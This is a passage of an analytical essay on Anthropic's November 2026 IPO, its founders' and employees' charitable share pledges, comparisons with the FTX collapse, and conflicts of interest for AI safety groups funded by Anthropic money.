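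Anthropic's success does not show that Bankman-Fried only needed more time, because FTX needed billions within days and nobody could have known in 2022 what its Anthropic shares would be worth four years later. A reader of *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), an EA Forum post by Jeff Kaufman, argued that he had not meant to defraud anyone and could soon have found the missing money. Others answered that he had said FTX could cover every customer's balance when it could not, and that taking money under false pretences is fraud even if the person expects to return it.

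Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, raising a record $81.3 billion, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and investors are still due to receive. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17. Three trading days later, on 24 November, they closed at $81.91, below the IPO price, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

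Part of the promised giving comes from Anthropic itself, which has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its employees have also pledged shares to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each one pledged by a newer employee. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the staff pledges and the matching gifts were worth about $156 billion in total at $95 a share. At the closing price on 24 November, they were worth about $135 billion.

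The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, so the promise covers about 1.34 billion. Those shares were worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation. By October they were worth nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), and at the IPO price they were worth $112 billion. Nobody can enforce the pledges, which the company describes in its own filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money or when.

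Pollard found in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that charities were not counting on immediate donations. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until the following November for much of theirs. Some of the money will probably take longer still because many donors use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on.

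### Money that had not arrived

Kaufman normally donates half of his income, and in December 2025 he was considering donating some of his savings too. He imagined having $200,000 to give to his favourite charity, which would receive $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. He could give it all immediately or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if he gave it immediately but by only 1% if he waited a year. He had also learned from running a pandemic-monitoring project that organisations take time to grow, so early money would help them use later money well.

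This is a good argument for a donor, who risks only his own savings. It is more dangerous for a charity that hires people because it expects $10 million next year. One reader wrote that the fraud at FTX was strange, but that the collapse of a young, unprofitable, fast-growing company was "decidedly predictable", and that the community had relied too heavily on the money being real. The same reader put the chance of Anthropic going public by the end of 2028 at 30%. Anthropic listed less than a year after that forecast, so this doubt was misplaced, but the general warning still applies to gifts that donors can revoke.

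Another reader expected the donors to give less than hoped, writing that few people under 40 give away millions after a sudden windfall because most become more selfish and find reasons to keep money they once meant to donate. Moskovitz was one of the rare exceptions. Anthropic's share matching reduces this risk, since an employee who pledges early gets up to three more shares for charity, but it does not bind the founders to their promises.

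Six days after Kaufman's post, jenn published *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, which revived the warnings of spring 2022 about grifters and extravagance. It also quoted a 2024 essay by the blogger Ozy, who thought parts of the movement still confused doing good with travelling, having adventures and meeting famous people. jenn concluded that these habits had never gone away and that new money might make them much worse. The post received 203 karma, compared with 103 for *Preparing for a Flush Future*, a February 2026 post about work, giving and conduct.

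A commenter on jenn's post recalled the economist Philip Trammell's advice that philanthropists should often save and invest instead of spending. The commenter thought that much of the FTX money might have been put aside if people had listened. But another pointed out that unspent money was especially exposed to clawbacks. Saving therefore helps a charity if its donor later goes broke, but doesn't protect it if the donated money was stolen.

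In the spring of 2026 a forum member argued that the field's real shortage was people who could assess grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had three grant investigators on its technical AI safety team in late 2025, and that year they handled more than $140 million. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world did such work seriously. If all of them worked at the pace of Coefficient's team, they could handle $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year. That would be enough if the founders gave AI safety 1% or 2% of their pledge each year, but far too little if they wanted to give most of it within a decade.

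The replies show more clearly what people had learned from 2022. An Anthropic employee objected that preparing for an IPO did not make one certain, and advised great caution about career decisions that would be hard to reverse. Another reader remembered people leaving well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when the Future Fund appeared. A few months later the fund's money was gone, and many more people were competing for the remaining funding. The reader guessed that perhaps hundreds had made choices they came to regret. The author added a warning to the top of the post, whereas nobody seems to have issued a similar one about the Future Fund while it was still making grants.

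### The comparison point by point

The two fortunes differ in most of the ways that mattered when FTX failed:

| | FTX in 2022 | Anthropic in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A fortune of about $24 billion | Pledged shares worth about $245 billion |
| Donors | Mainly one man | Seven founders, about half the staff and the company |
| Legality | Theft of customers' deposits | No known fraud |
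| Accounts | Private, with no chief financial officer | Published for investors |
| Timing | Many grants within weeks | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Recipients' work | Rarely about crypto exchanges | Sometimes about Anthropic itself |

Having many donors makes charities less likely to lose everything because donors back out, but it doesn't protect them from a fall in the share price. If each of the seven founders independently had a 20% chance of abandoning the pledge, charities would lose a fifth of the money on average, just as they would with a single donor who had the same chance of backing out. But the chance of losing everything would be about one in 78,000 instead of one in five. If the share price halved, however, the gifts from all seven founders, the employees and the company's fund would be worth half as much.

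A collapse like FTX's still looks much less likely. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, while FTX could not find $8 billion for its customers. He also put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its future depends on continued growth. But these commitments are now public, whereas in 2022 a charity that wanted to know whether FTX was financially sound had to rely on the opinions of investors who had not examined it closely.

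Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains who controls the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint and remove a majority of the board. The founders have a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI, the directors had the power to fire Altman, but his staff and Microsoft could make the decision unworkable. Anthropic's founders and staff would not need to threaten to leave, because the rules already let them overrule the Trust.

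Recipients of money from FTX or Anthropic have a motive to admire the donors. Nathan Young, who had written in 2022 about feeling anxious around so much money, reported that friends outside the movement had said effective altruists have an incentive to flatter any group about to become rich, and Young had no good answer. Even after the collapse, Young had sometimes avoided insulting Bankman-Fried in case he became powerful again. This is unusually direct evidence of how money affects what people say, because Bankman-Fried had nothing left to give by then. Anthropic, though, has had outspoken critics within the community for years, at least since Habryka compared its leaders with FTX's in 2023.

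A commenter also thought the discussion of 2022 had left out the question "Are we sure this money is got ethically?" An audit could have answered that for FTX by detecting the fraud, but it would not settle the question for Anthropic, because people who think that building advanced AI endangers everyone would object to the money even if the audit showed that every dollar was legal.

### Paying the people who judge Anthropic

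The Future Fund's grantees mostly studied AI, pandemics and other subjects that had little to do with FTX's profits. Some groups hoping for money from Anthropic's staff test the company's models, advise governments on regulating it or campaign to stop what it is doing. Early in 2026 a forum member compared this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug does not work.

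This can happen without donors demanding anything. Employees who believe in Anthropic's approach will tend to support research that fits it, such as better tests for its models, and give less to groups that want the company to slow down. Those groups then grow more slowly, and researchers looking for jobs notice. Another commenter pointed out that the process starts with hiring, since people who think the company should not exist rarely apply to work there.

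One objection is that Anthropic's thousands of employees do not think alike, and some may well fund the company's critics. Government institutes and older foundations were also starting to pay for AI safety work. The forum member accepted both points and proposed some tests of the argument. If it was right, then within five years money from Anthropic's shares should exceed 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and organisations that had called for binding limits on AI companies should have grown more slowly than the rest of the field.

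The first test would be very easy to pass. If all other donors gave $300 million a year, $200 million from Anthropic's founders and staff would be 40% of the total, and $200 million is less than 0.2% of the founders' pledge alone. Such a share would show that the field depended on this money, but not that the money had changed anyone's conclusions. The second test is more useful because it compares organisations by what they recommend, although groups that campaign for limits could also grow slowly because they are badly run or unpopular.

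A commenter under jenn's post, who was more concerned about donors with a stake in AI companies than about students scamming free trips, made the most detailed proposals for safeguards. These covered any donor who still worked at a leading AI company or held much of their wealth in AI shares. Organisations would disclose whether they took money from such donors and how much. Many would limit it to a fixed share of their budgets, and those with sensitive roles in AI policy would refuse large gifts. Funders could also support these sensitive organisations for longer periods, or agree to independent protection in case a donor stopped paying because of the organisations' findings. Other donors would fund more criticism of AI work that the new donors might prefer to leave alone.

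Disclosure takes little effort and would let readers judge a report for themselves. A cap is harder for an organisation to manage. An organisation that gets $4 million from other donors and limits Anthropic money to 20% of its budget can accept $1 million from Anthropic sources. If the other donors assume that Anthropic's staff will take over and cut their support to $2 million, the cap falls to $500,000 and the budget shrinks from $5 million to $2.5 million. So caps only work if donors without ties to the company keep giving. Longer grants avoid this problem, but the donor has to agree to give up some control.

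The commenter also worried about grantmakers who advise several donors. Such an adviser might hesitate to recommend a campaign for a pause in AI development, even to a client with no stake in Anthropic, because clients from AI companies might feel that they were paying for the campaign indirectly when their gifts to other groups freed up money for it. Public disclosure by charities would not reveal this kind of influence, and Habryka had had the same worry about Open Philanthropy.

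It is unclear whether any organisation has adopted the caps or the longer agreements for this purpose. The best precedent comes from two donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, who gave away their Anthropic stake. This removed their own financial interest in the company, though the commenter noted that it may have passed the conflict on to whoever received the shares. Effective Ventures introduced checks on large donors after FTX, but these screen for misconduct, so an Anthropic employee with a clean record would pass them.

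Anthropic also spends directly on politics. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. The gift is public, so anyone who hears from the group can take the source into account. This is much harder with a think tank that receives many smaller gifts from individual employees, which is a good reason to start with disclosure.

### The split of November 2026

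The argument became public just as the money was about to arrive. For most of its history, Anthropic had counted people who work on AI safety among its closest allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some prominent ones openly broke with the company before the listing and began to treat it as a threat. Critics also had an older objection to Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in early 2026, which they said dropped what many in the community understood as a commitment to pause development if the risks became too high. Anthropic said it made the change because holding back alone would leave the field to less responsible companies.

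On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company also told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

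Anthropic replied that it wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push its competitors to do the same. This is the inside strategy again. Commercial success is part of the argument, because rivals have little reason to copy a careful company that fails. But the listing only shows that investors wanted to own shares in Anthropic. Testing the claim would require finding safety measures that competitors adopted because of Anthropic, and weighing them against any that Anthropic dropped because of its competitors. If the old policy did promise a pause, that promise counts among the measures Anthropic dropped.

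Critics also disagreed about whether effective altruism was to blame. On the day of the listing, Williams published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), which argued that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, had argued earlier on the same website that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs. This resembles the charge of naive consequentialism against Bankman-Fried, but with much more at stake. In the FTX case, though, a colleague testified about how Bankman-Fried reasoned about rules and risk, and the argument about AI companies needs similar evidence about the people who make decisions there.

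FTX comes up most in criticism from people who oppose effective altruism as a whole. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and begins the case against the movement with Bankman-Fried. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Manifund, a fundraising platform close to the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison for an administrative job despite an uproar. Dina, in the less hostile *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), finds it ironic that another fortune is coming to a movement still recovering from FTX.

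Ellison's new job may be evidence about the movement's judgement, but neither it nor Bankman-Fried's crimes show whether Anthropic's models are safe. FTX is relevant to how charities should treat rich donors. To use it against Anthropic, a critic has to show that the company shares a specific weakness with FTX, as Habryka tried to do. Dario Amodei now denies any link to effective altruism, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), but his denial does not answer complaints about what the company does.

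Coxon's complaint was of that kind, since he thought Anthropic was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. OpenAI is a closer precedent for such complaints than FTX. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI mainly because they did not think its leaders took safety seriously enough or could be trusted with such powerful technology. Some of Anthropic's critics now say much the same about those founders. The pause that many people thought Anthropic had promised also resembles the computing power that OpenAI promised its alignment team and never fully delivered. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, but critics think both companies gave up a commitment once it became hard to keep.

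Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's filing that the company did not intend to slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its main business plan was to have AI improve AI. He thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), published the day before, he had praised the company for making real sacrifices to take bold positions and for building a relatively strong safety culture, though not a strong enough one. He thought Anthropic could be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. He wrote that it mainly needs to fix some poor operations if its methods can solve the safety problem, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problem goes well beyond those methods.
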